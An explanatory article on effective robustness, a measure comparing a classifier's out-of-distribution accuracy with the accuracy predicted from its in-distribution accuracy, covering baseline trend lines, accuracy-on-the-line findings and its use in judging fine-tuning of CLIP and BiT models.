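# Effective robustness as a measure of robust fine-tuning methods

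## What does effective robustness measure?

Effective robustness is a classification model's accuracy on unfamiliar test data minus the accuracy predicted from its results on ordinary test data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to compare image classifiers. Researchers now also use it to judge ways of fine-tuning large pretrained models.

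Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large, general dataset. The image model CLIP, from 2021, learned from pairs of pictures and captions. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training made each picture's embedding more similar to that of its caption. One can then use the model zero-shot, meaning without training it on the task's data. To classify photographs, one writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose phrase has the embedding most similar to the photograph's.

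Zero-shot accuracy is often poor on data very different from the pretraining data. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) gives satellite images as an example. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples of the target task. Standard fine-tuning can change all the weights (for CLIP, often only all those of the image network), and nothing in the procedure protects the model's earlier abilities.

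Measuring the effect of fine-tuning requires two kinds of test data. An in-distribution (ID) test set resembles the data used for training or fine-tuning. For models fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, the ID test set is the ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set covers the same task with data gathered differently. The difference is a natural distribution shift if it comes from how people collected real images, and not from altering existing ones.

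Suzuki and colleagues tested a mid-sized CLIP model on the ID set and five OOD sets before and after fine-tuning it on ImageNet. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | After standard fine-tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set (ID) | 68.3 | 81.3 | +13.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 71.2 | +9.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 66.1 | −11.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 46.1 | −2.2 |
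| ObjectNet | 55.4 | 53.3 | −2.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 37.8 | −12.2 |
| Mean of the five OOD sets | 58.7 | 54.9 | −3.8 |

Recent papers still report this problem. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports nearly the same figures for the same model, and *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes existing methods that fit the fine-tuning data better but perform worse on shifted data as training continues.

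Results on four of the five OOD sets suggest that this CLIP model became less robust. But it gained 9.3 points on ImageNet-V2, which could reflect added robustness or just the gain any model would get from scoring 13 points higher on ImageNet. The table alone is not enough to tell which.

### The usual ImageNet shifts

The five OOD sets differ considerably in how far they depart from ImageNet, and ImageNet-V2 is the closest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built it from 10,000 new images by repeating the original collection process as faithfully as they could, with photographs from the same website and period and the same labelling instructions. Models still lost 11 to 14 points on it. There is some dispute about how much of that loss is real. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later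 estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6% after correcting for statistical bias in how the set was built.

ImageNet-R, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues, consists of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, embroidery, toys and sculptures. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out such pictures. ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet as a set of photographs supplied by crowd workers, with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint. ObjectNet has 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet.

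ImageNet-A differs from the other test sets because its makers used a model to select the images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes downloading photographs for each class, running them through a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network), and deleting those it classified correctly. The 7,500 photographs that remain are unaltered, but they are hard for ResNet-50 by construction. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on them, while above that level accuracy rises very quickly as models get stronger, so a single straight line does not fit the results.

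### Why OOD accuracy is not enough

Comparing the robustness of two models by OOD accuracy alone can mislead, because ID accuracy is a confounder: better classifiers tend to do better on every test set, so a high OOD accuracy may reflect general skill and nothing specific to the shift. In a hypothetical example from Taori and colleagues, model A reaches 80% accuracy on the ID test set and 75% on the OOD test set, while model B reaches 90% and 76%. B has the higher OOD accuracy by one point, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, while A's drops by only 5. It seems more natural to call A the robust model and B the accurate one.

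One might then compare the drops instead. For this pair that gives the sensible answer, but in general it does not work either, since a model can narrow the gap by getting worse. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers in several ways and tested them on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. A plain ResNet-50 scored 92.1% on the ordinary images and 36.1% on the renditions, a gap of 56.0 points. A version trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input scored 74.9% and 31.4%. The gap fell to 43.5 points, and the model was worse on both sets. (A model that guessed at random would have no gap at all.)

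The size of the drop also varies with accuracy among ordinary models. In the ImageNet-V2 experiment of Recht and colleagues, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a loss of 12.5 points. The most accurate model they tested fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of only 10.7 points, although nobody had designed it for robustness. A model's OOD accuracy should therefore be compared with what is normal for models of the same ID accuracy.

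### The baseline trend and the score

Taori and colleagues defined what is normal using 78 baseline models, which are classifiers trained on the standard ImageNet training set with no technique aimed at robustness. They measured each model's ID and OOD accuracy. When the OOD set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, they computed ID accuracy on the matching classes so that the two numbers are comparable. They then fitted a line to the resulting points, which lie close to a line for many natural shifts. The fitted function is the baseline trend, β, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy that a typical baseline model with ID accuracy x would have.

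The line is straight on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy x, written as a fraction, by

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39, 90% becomes 2.20 and 95% becomes 2.94. The scale stretches out the region near 100%, where a few points are hard to gain: going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and it counts for more than going from 50% to 60%. Taori and colleagues chose it mainly because it gave the best straight fits. It has a further convenience. A straight line in plain accuracy can run below zero, and the one that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2 does so for any model under about 18% on ImageNet. On the logit scale this cannot happen, because converting back always yields a value between 0 and 1. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*,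 write the whole function out as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where expit is the inverse of the logit, and the slope w and intercept b come from an ordinary linear regression on the baseline models. The effective robustness of a model f, for which the usual symbol is ρ, is then

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

On a plot of OOD accuracy (y-axis) against ID accuracy (x-axis), ρ is the vertical distance from the line to the model. Taori and colleagues express it in percentage points.

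To calculate ρ for the two hypothetical models, suppose the line has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.55, which are invented values that describe no real test set. For model A, logit(0.80) is 1.386. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.55 gives 0.698, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of 66.8%. A reached 75%, so its ρ is +8.2 points. For model B, logit(0.90) is 2.197, and the same steps give 1.427 and a predicted accuracy of 80.7%. B reached 76%, so its ρ is −4.7 points. Although B's OOD accuracy is 1 point higher than A's, its ρ is 12.9 points lower.

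A model with a ρ of zero is typical for its ID accuracy, and a typical model may still lose a lot of accuracy under the shift. A model with a positive ρ can also lose accuracy. One of the better results that Taori and colleagues report on ImageNet-V2 came from a very large network trained with 300 million extra images. Its ρ was +1.1 points, because its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points where the trend predicted a drop of 8.6. Humans do about equally well on ImageNet-V2 and the original ImageNet test set. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), which applied the same score to models during fine-tuning, adds that a model can sit far above the line and still have low OOD accuracy if its ID accuracy is low.

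This measure can now be applied to the fine-tuned CLIP model, which gained 9.3 points on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues published their line in plain accuracy, as 1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. Applied to the figures of Suzuki and colleagues, it predicts 55.6% for the zero-shot model, which reached 61.9%, and 70.0% for the fine-tuned one, which reached 71.2%. So ρ fell from about +6.3 to about +1.2. This calculation is rough because it combines two separate experiments and uses a line without the logit scale, and because an accuracy measured on 10,000 test images is uncertain by about one point either way. Still, it suggests the less flattering reading, that accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose less than the gain on ImageNet would predict.

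### Why a positive score is not sufficient

Because ρ compares a model with a prediction, there are two ways to raise it. The model's OOD accuracy can go up, or its ID accuracy can go down and take the prediction with it. A method that made a model worse on both test sets could therefore earn a higher ρ. Taori and colleagues saw this and defined a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares the model f′ that a method produces with the same model f without the method:

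τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f).

The two quantities are linked. From the definitions it follows that

ρ(f′) − ρ(f) = τ(f′) − [β(acc_ID(f′)) − β(acc_ID(f))],

or in words, the change in effective robustness is the change in OOD accuracy minus the change in what the trend predicts. Suppose some method had turned model B above into model A. With the invented line, ρ would have risen by 12.9 points, from −4.7 to +8.2. But τ would be −1 point, and the entire improvement would come from a prediction that fell by 13.9 points. Anyone who simply needs correct answers on the shifted data would be slightly better off without the method. Taori and colleagues therefore asked that a useful method achieve positive ρ and positive τ together.

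In adversarial training, an algorithm slightly alters the pixels of each training image in whatever way most misleads the model, and the model learns to classify the altered image correctly. We might hope that such a model also copes with small natural changes. ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test set made from video, tests this. ID accuracy is measured on one anchor frame per clip. For OOD accuracy, a clip counts as wrong if the model misclassifies any of up to 20 similar frames nearby.

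Across the adversarially trained models in the study, ρ on this test set averaged +6.7 points. For the models based on ResNet-50, which can be compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, ρ averaged +4.3 points but τ averaged −8.5. If the ordinary ResNet-50 sat on the line, the predicted accuracy of the adversarially trained versions must have averaged nearly 13 points lower. Adversarial training had made the models steadier from frame to frame, but so much less accurate overall that the ordinary network still did better on the worst frames.

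Whether adversarial training helps depends on the model and the shift, so τ has to be checked each time. On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues found one adversarially trained model, with extra layers to remove noise, that had a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7 points. Adversarial training lowered the OOD accuracy of the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on the same images.

Requiring positive ρ and positive τ makes sense when the starting model lies on the line, because any positive ρ then comes from the method. Zero-shot CLIP, however, starts well above the line. On ImageNet-V2, the rough calculation above gives standard fine-tuning a τ of +9.3 and a ρ of +1.2. It therefore meets both conditions, though ρ only barely, even as it loses about five of the six points of effective robustness the model started with. For a robust fine-tuning method such as WiSE-FT, which averages the weights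 of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, the zero-shot model's ρ is therefore as relevant a benchmark as zero.

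## When do models follow a single trend line?

A model's ρ is informative only if models without special robustness lie close to the baseline trend β. They do on many test sets, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line," but it is not guaranteed. Classical theory about shifted data limits the gap between a model's ID and OOD accuracy. Within that limit, two models with the same ID accuracy could still have very different OOD accuracy.

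### How widely the line holds

The usual measure of fit is r², the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line explains. It is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted their lines to the 78 standard ones. r² was 1.00 after rounding on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, which consists of video frames. Taori and colleagues suggest that the fit was worse on YTBB-Robust because its categories match ImageNet's classes poorly, and that having only 2,530 images may also contribute. The mismatch seems the better explanation, since r² was 0.95 on another video test set with only 1,109 images.

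All of these models were ImageNet classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked much more widely, with over 3,000 models and several kinds of image data. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They used the probit scale, a close relative of the logit scale. It replaces an accuracy by the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. These are some of their fits:

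| ID data | OOD data | Models | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection process | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
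| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from other camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers fall on the same line as neural networks, though these models have little in common. Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularisation and the optimisation algorithm, stopped training early, and trained on as little as 1% of the data. Each change moved models along the line but not off it, with an r² of 0.99 every time. If the usual ways of making a classifier better or worse leave ρ at about zero, a clearly positive ρ needs another explanation.

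Miller and colleagues list the wildlife data among the linear trends, but for models trained from scratch, the line leaves almost half the variation unexplained. Models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line on these data, so a single β would not fit both groups.

*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image changes that gradually get stronger, also reports that ID and OOD accuracy are correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy under these changes, but their higher ID accuracy accounted for the advantage.

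### Two explanations for the line

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a deliberately simple case. There are two equally common classes, and each example is a list x of d numbers. The examples scatter around a centre, which is μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and picks the class from the sign of θ·x, the weighted sum of the numbers. That sum follows a normal distribution, so the accuracy depends only on how many standard deviations lie between its mean and zero:

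probit(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖),

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Now suppose the shift multiplies the centre by a, moves it a distance c in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by h. The same calculation gives

probit(acc_OOD) = (a/h) · probit(acc_ID) + (c/(hσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The term with a/h is a straight line, and its slope is the same for every classifier. With a = 0.7 and h = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy would reach 81.5% on the shifted data, and one with 95% would reach 87.5%. The term with Δ differs between classifiers and would scatter them around the line. But in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ is close to zero. Miller and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the scatter is no larger than

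(c/(hσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d),

which shrinks towards zero as d grows.

The proof assumes that θ does not depend on Δ. Pretraining on other data can violate this assumption because those data may contain information about the shift. The model can then lie above the line, a departure that ρ is meant to detect.

The toy model no longer predicts a line when the shift changes the shape of the data's covariance. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and adding noise of equal strength in every direction alters that pattern. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images and found an r² of only 0.44 with equal noise in every direction, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The toy model's prediction therefore held for real networks, although only for artificial noise. It does not explain why the artificial corruptions used in CIFAR-10-C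 give straighter trends when applied to ImageNet than to the CIFAR-10 test images.

Mania and Sra proposed a different explanation, based on how similar models' mistakes are. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as two conditions: a model rarely gets an image right that a more accurate model gets wrong, and images have similar probabilities of occurring in the ID and the OOD data. If model B is more accurate than model A, the first condition means that B gets right nearly everything A does, plus some further images. B's lead over A is roughly the share of those further images in the test set. Under the second condition, they are about as common in the OOD test set, so B's lead is about as large there. When this holds for every pair of models, they keep their order and spacing, and the points fall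 near a line.

Mania and Sra's condition fits ImageNet-V2 well, where Recht and colleagues fitted a line with a slope of 1.11 in plain accuracy. It is harder to apply to ImageNet-R, because ImageNet's annotators left out the paintings and sculptures that make up that test set. Mania and Sra checked their condition only on dataset replications such as ImageNet-V2. According to Miller and colleagues, whether the condition can predict which other shifts will produce a line is still an open question.

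### Bends and scatter

Shared mistakes also explain why the trend on ImageNet-A bends at the accuracy of ResNet-50. The makers of ImageNet-A removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly. A weaker model mostly succeeds on images that ResNet-50 also gets right, so it scores near the chance level of 0.5%, while a stronger model can get some of the remaining images right. Taori and colleagues found that above ResNet-50's accuracy, each further point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so they fitted separate lines on either side of the bend.

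Two lines describe the points better, but the steep one makes ρ fragile. ID accuracy for this comparison comes from 10,000 ImageNet images of the matching 200 classes. An accuracy near 90% on that many images is uncertain by about 0.6 points, and a slope of 8 turns this into almost 5 points of predicted OOD accuracy. (Part of the error is common to all the models, because they share the same test images, and so cancels out.)

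ID and OOD accuracy hardly follow a line on Camelyon17, a dataset of breast tissue samples from several hospitals. The task is to detect tumours in samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced it but did not eliminate it. One possible cause is that many samples come from the same slide and look alike, so models tend to get whole groups of them right or wrong together. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 images, filling the test set with near-copies did make OOD accuracy more variable.

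### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

Teney and colleagues found a downward trend within the scatter on Camelyon17. They took ten copies of a network, each pretrained with a different random seed, and froze all but the last layer. They then retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every group that shared a pretrained network, classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. These covered a wider range and clearly showed the downward trend, along with an upward one. This suggests that OOD accuracy rises to a peak and then falls as the model adapts further to the ID data.

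The choice of models can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten pretrained networks and kept only the classifiers from the tenth epoch, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Wenzel and colleagues had seen such a band in an earlier large study and reported no trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy on any dataset. Adding more architectures does not necessarily reveal the pattern, because different architectures often fail in similar ways. Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets and found inverse correlations, to differing extents, on four of them.

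This complicates the argument from shared mistakes. If researchers mostly compare models that learn the same things to different degrees, they should expect a line, and that line partly reflects which models they sampled. The line can still be a useful baseline, because the sample may well represent the models people train. But this dependence on the sample gives less reason to expect a fine-tuned model to stay on a line fitted to other models.

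A common cause of inverse trends is a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If most photographs of cats are indoors and most photographs of dogs outdoors, a model can do well on similar photographs by looking at the background. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied datasets of this kind by training 500 models on each. In their setup, a majority group made up 90% of the ID data and a minority group 10%, while the OOD test set contained equal numbers of both. So

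acc_ID = 0.9 · acc_majority + 0.1 · acc_minority,

acc_OOD = 0.5 · acc_majority + 0.5 · acc_minority.

Suppose a change to the model raises accuracy by 2 points on the majority and lowers it by 3 on the minority. ID accuracy then rises by 1.5 points and OOD accuracy falls by 0.5.

Liang and colleagues found that the models lay close to a single curve, along which performance on the minority group first fell as performance on the majority group rose, and then both rose together. The probit scale straightened the curve only on datasets without a spurious correlation. They confirmed in a controlled experiment that the spurious correlation caused the curve. As they strengthened the link between the misleading feature and the label, keeping the number of training images and the sizes of the two groups fixed, the curve became more pronounced at each step. A curve this tight could in principle serve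 as a baseline, but β is usually defined as a straight line on the rescaled axes, so it would give the wrong baseline for many of these models.

Wrong labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images. Their training set had a spurious link between region and label, and in one version they also corrupted labels at random with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted the corrupted training set perfectly, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive for networks trained on clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks that did not fit the corrupted labels perfectly.

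The proposed mechanism is memorisation. A wrong label contradicts the features that really indicate the class, so a model can fit it only by using irrelevant ones, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Relying on many of them need not hurt much on ID data. But a shift can push them all in an unhelpful direction at once, and their small contributions add up. For a linear classifier that scores an example by a weighted sum and assigns the positive class if the sum is above zero, they prove that a shift overturns a correct positive classification with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

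Γ = k (mγ − C/k)² / (2s²M²).

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and m and M are the smallest and largest sizes of its weights on them. γ measures how strongly the average shift points against those weights, s measures how much the shift varies, and C is the highest score of any positive example. The result requires that C is at most mγk, which means that the average shift is large enough to cancel the score of any positive example. For example, if we use the made-up values m = M = s = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, the probability of an error is at least 12% with 25 nuisance features and above 99.9% with 100.

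More training data does not fix this, because a larger dataset with the same noise rate has more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. However, corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5 is extreme, and in a similar experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the correlation stayed positive at low noise rates. These results show that memorised noise can reverse the trend, but they provide little evidence of how often it does so on ordinary datasets.

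*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a good overall trend line can hide parts of a test set where models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. It uses an optimisation procedure to search OOD test sets for the subset where ID and OOD accuracy are most negatively correlated. On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole OOD set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. On a set of sketches, the search found a negative correlation only in subsets of up to about 8% of the images.

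A search for negative correlations is likely to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The result is therefore not peculiar to the models used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had only a weak one. These checks make the X-ray result hard to dismiss, though nobody would have collected that subset on purpose. The preprint's abstract calls the positive correlation "often an artifact" of pooling different images, while the conference abstract says only that it can be one.

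Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading OOD datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They see this as a defect because a dataset with a clean upward line cannot show whether a model relies on harmful spurious correlations. But a clean line is desirable for computing ρ, so the score works best on shifts where ordinary improvements already help and is least dependable where robustness and ID accuracy conflict.

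### How a poor fit distorts the score

A model's ρ includes both any robustness it has and any error in β at its ID accuracy, and ρ alone doesn't show how much comes from each. On Camelyon17, the OOD accuracy of ordinary models with 95% ID accuracy varies by about 45 points. Wherever the fitted line falls at 95%, at least one of these models must have a ρ of about 22 points or more, positive or negative, so a ρ of +20 for a new method would not be evidence of robustness.

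Inverse trends, in which OOD accuracy rises as ID accuracy falls, create a further problem. Where one exists, stopping training earlier may raise both τ and ρ, if ρ is measured against an upward-sloping β. The gain in OOD accuracy would be real, but it would come with a loss in ID accuracy, and the same trade would have been available in any ordinary training run.

*Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, describes r² as the usual way to decide whether models follow a single line. The typical distance of a baseline model from the line, against which ρ has to be judged, is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the models' OOD accuracies. If that standard deviation were 10 points, and ignoring the rescaling, the typical distance would be 0.6 points at an r² of 0.996, 2.2 points at 0.95, 4.1 points at 0.83 and 6.8 points at 0.536. Some of the best values of ρ that Taori and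 colleagues report for accurate models on ImageNet-V2 are between 1.1 and 2.1 points, which is noticeable only because the fit is so tight. Values that small would be indistinguishable from the scatter around a looser fit like the one for YTBB-Robust.

However, r² also depends on which models are in the sample. Adding very weak models stretches the range of accuracies and can raise r² without bringing any other model closer to the line. Mean absolute error, the average absolute value of ρ among the baseline models, avoids this problem. It is best computed on models left out of the fit. Because it is in accuracy points, one can compare it directly with a method's ρ. A ρ of 3 points means little if baseline models are 4 points from the line on average, but much more if they are 0.5 points from it.

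A bootstrap interval measures how well the data determine the line's position. Taori and colleagues resampled their baseline models with replacement 1,000 times, refitted the line each time and marked a 95% confidence region. A wide region suggests that there are too few baseline models, or that the model under test lies outside their range of ID accuracy. The region can be narrow even when the line fits poorly, because a few hundred widely scattered models can fix the line's position quite precisely while most of them lie far from it.

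The bootstrap doesn't detect a curve either, because all 1,000 lines would be straight and would miss it in the same places. Plotting the baseline models' own ρ against their ID accuracy is more useful. If a straight line is adequate, the plot has no pattern. If the trend bends, as it does on ImageNet-A, a single line leaves positive values at both ends and negative ones in the middle, so very weak and very strong models look robust only because of their position on the curve.

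## What happens to effective robustness during fine-tuning?

Effective robustness became a way to judge fine-tuning in 2021, when CLIP's developers compared their model with the ImageNet classifiers that Taori and colleagues had tested. Zero-shot CLIP lay far above the baseline trend. Its best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels, but lost much less accuracy on shifted data. Across CLIP model sizes, the gap between ID and OOD accuracy was up to 75% smaller than for the ImageNet classifiers.

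The developers then adapted the best version to ImageNet by linear probing. They left the image network unchanged and used ImageNet's labelled training images to fit a new final layer on the network's embeddings. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, but fell by 1.9 on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R, and hardly changed on two video test sets.

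We can calculate ρ on ImageNet-V2 from the line that Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues fitted in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, which has slope 0.9225 and intercept −0.4896 on the logit scale. The line predicts 64.2% accuracy for the zero-shot model, which reached 70.1%, and 75.8% for the adapted model, which reached 75.9%. So ρ fell from +5.9 points to about zero while OOD accuracy rose. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, so ρ must have fallen for any trend line that slopes upward.

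CLIP's developers also fitted classifiers to smaller samples of 1 to 128 labelled images per class. ρ fell as the number of images and the ImageNet accuracy rose. But the zero-shot model was also more robust than a few-shot classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, so higher ID accuracy can't fully explain the decline.

Linear probing replaces CLIP's text-based classifier with a new one, which might cause the loss of effective robustness. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021) avoided this change in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*. Their BASIC models follow CLIP's design but were trained on 16 times as many image-text pairs, and the largest reaches 85.7% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Pham and colleagues continued training these models on 1% to 50% of ImageNet's labelled images, with the same objective as before and the class names as captions. Accuracy rose on ImageNet but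 fell on every shifted test set except ImageNet-V2, where it stayed level for the largest model and rose slightly for the medium one. In the worst case, accuracy rose 3 points on ImageNet and fell 8.3 points on ImageNet-R.

Pham and colleagues doubt that the models simply overfitted a small dataset, because training on more labelled images made them less robust. They also warn that their experiment shows a correlation and does not prove that ImageNet's labels are the cause.

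### Fine-tuning epoch by epoch

Andreassen and colleagues measured ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch of fine-tuning. They used two groups of models:

- Six networks, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The OOD test set was CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the CIFAR-10 collection process.
- Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets of three sizes. Their pretraining data were ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT, an internal Google dataset of 300 million images. The fine-tuning data were CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and the OOD test sets for ImageNet were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

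In both groups, ρ started near zero, rose to a peak and then declined. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 it was close to zero by the end.

For the BiT models, Andreassen and colleagues trained only the final layer, so the ImageNet results cover only linear probing. On the six smaller networks, they found about the same ρ whether they trained only the last layer or all the weights, although training all the weights led to higher final accuracy. Changing the learning rate or the loss function also made little difference to ρ.

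A model's ρ can fall even while its accuracy improves on both test sets. The table below illustrates this with the ImageNet-V2 line and invented accuracies for four checkpoints. The last column divides ρ by the gap between ID accuracy and predicted OOD accuracy, which is what ρ would be if the model lost no accuracy under the shift.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | ρ | ρ as a share of the gap |
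|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 8.8 | 7.5 | +1.3 | 53% |
| 50.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 | +5.0 | 42% |
| 70.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 | +3.8 | 29% |
| 85.0 | 75.5 | 75.2 | +0.3 | 3% |

Between the second checkpoint and the last, OOD accuracy rises by 32.5 points. The prediction based on ID accuracy rises by 37.2 points, so ρ falls by 4.7 points. The model keeps improving on the shifted data, but by less than ordinary models do for the same gain in ID accuracy.

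### Is the peak real?

Part of the peak comes from the shape of the baseline trend. A model whose OOD accuracy always equalled its ID accuracy would be perfectly robust throughout, yet its ρ on the ImageNet-V2 line would rise from 2.5 points at an ID accuracy of 10% to about 13 points at 65%, then fall to 9.8 points at 85%. When Andreassen and colleagues expressed ρ as a share of the gap, as in the last column above, the peak disappeared and the curves mostly declined throughout fine-tuning. The early rise in ρ therefore doesn't mean that the model first becomes more robust. A model with a new final layer begins near chance, where the gap is small and ρ can't be large. Zero-shot CLIP already has a working classifier, so its ρ starts high and only declines.

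Mixing two models that have zero ρ can even produce a positive ρ. Andreassen and colleagues describe a classifier that picks one of two models at random for each image. Its ID and OOD accuracies are averages of theirs, so it lies on a straight line between them, while the baseline trend in plain accuracy curves below that line. For example, if two models lie exactly on the ImageNet-V2 trend, with ID accuracies of 10% and 85%, and each is used half the time, the mixture has an ID accuracy of 47.5% and an OOD accuracy of 41.3%. The trend predicts an OOD accuracy of 35.8%, so the mixture has a ρ of +5.5 points, even though it is much less accurate than the better of the two models.

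Two findings suggest that the ρ of pretrained models is more than an effect of passing through middling accuracy. First, Andreassen and colleagues also trained networks from random initial weights, and none had a notable ρ at any stage, though they could do only one such run for the large BiT architecture. Second, they looked at the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that every baseline model got wrong. The largest JFT-pretrained BiT model, stopped at its peak ρ, classified 10% of them correctly, or 237 images. No mixture of baseline models could get any of these right. The 237 images came from 198 classes, and Andreassen and colleagues found no pattern in them.

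### What makes the peak higher?

Larger models generally reached a higher peak, as did models pretrained on larger and more varied data. To vary the amount of pretraining data within a single dataset, Andreassen and colleagues took BiT models pretrained on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The peak rose with the number of pretraining images up to 32 million and then levelled off, perhaps because every model had the same number of pretraining steps. The smallest BiT model pretrained on ImageNet alone was an exception that Andreassen and colleagues could not explain. It had a higher peak than larger models and than models of the same size pretrained on more data.

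Training on a narrower dataset between pre-training and fine-tuning also slightly reduced effective robustness. BiT models trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet before CIFAR-10 had a peak effective robustness about 1 point lower than those that went straight from ImageNet-21k to CIFAR-10.

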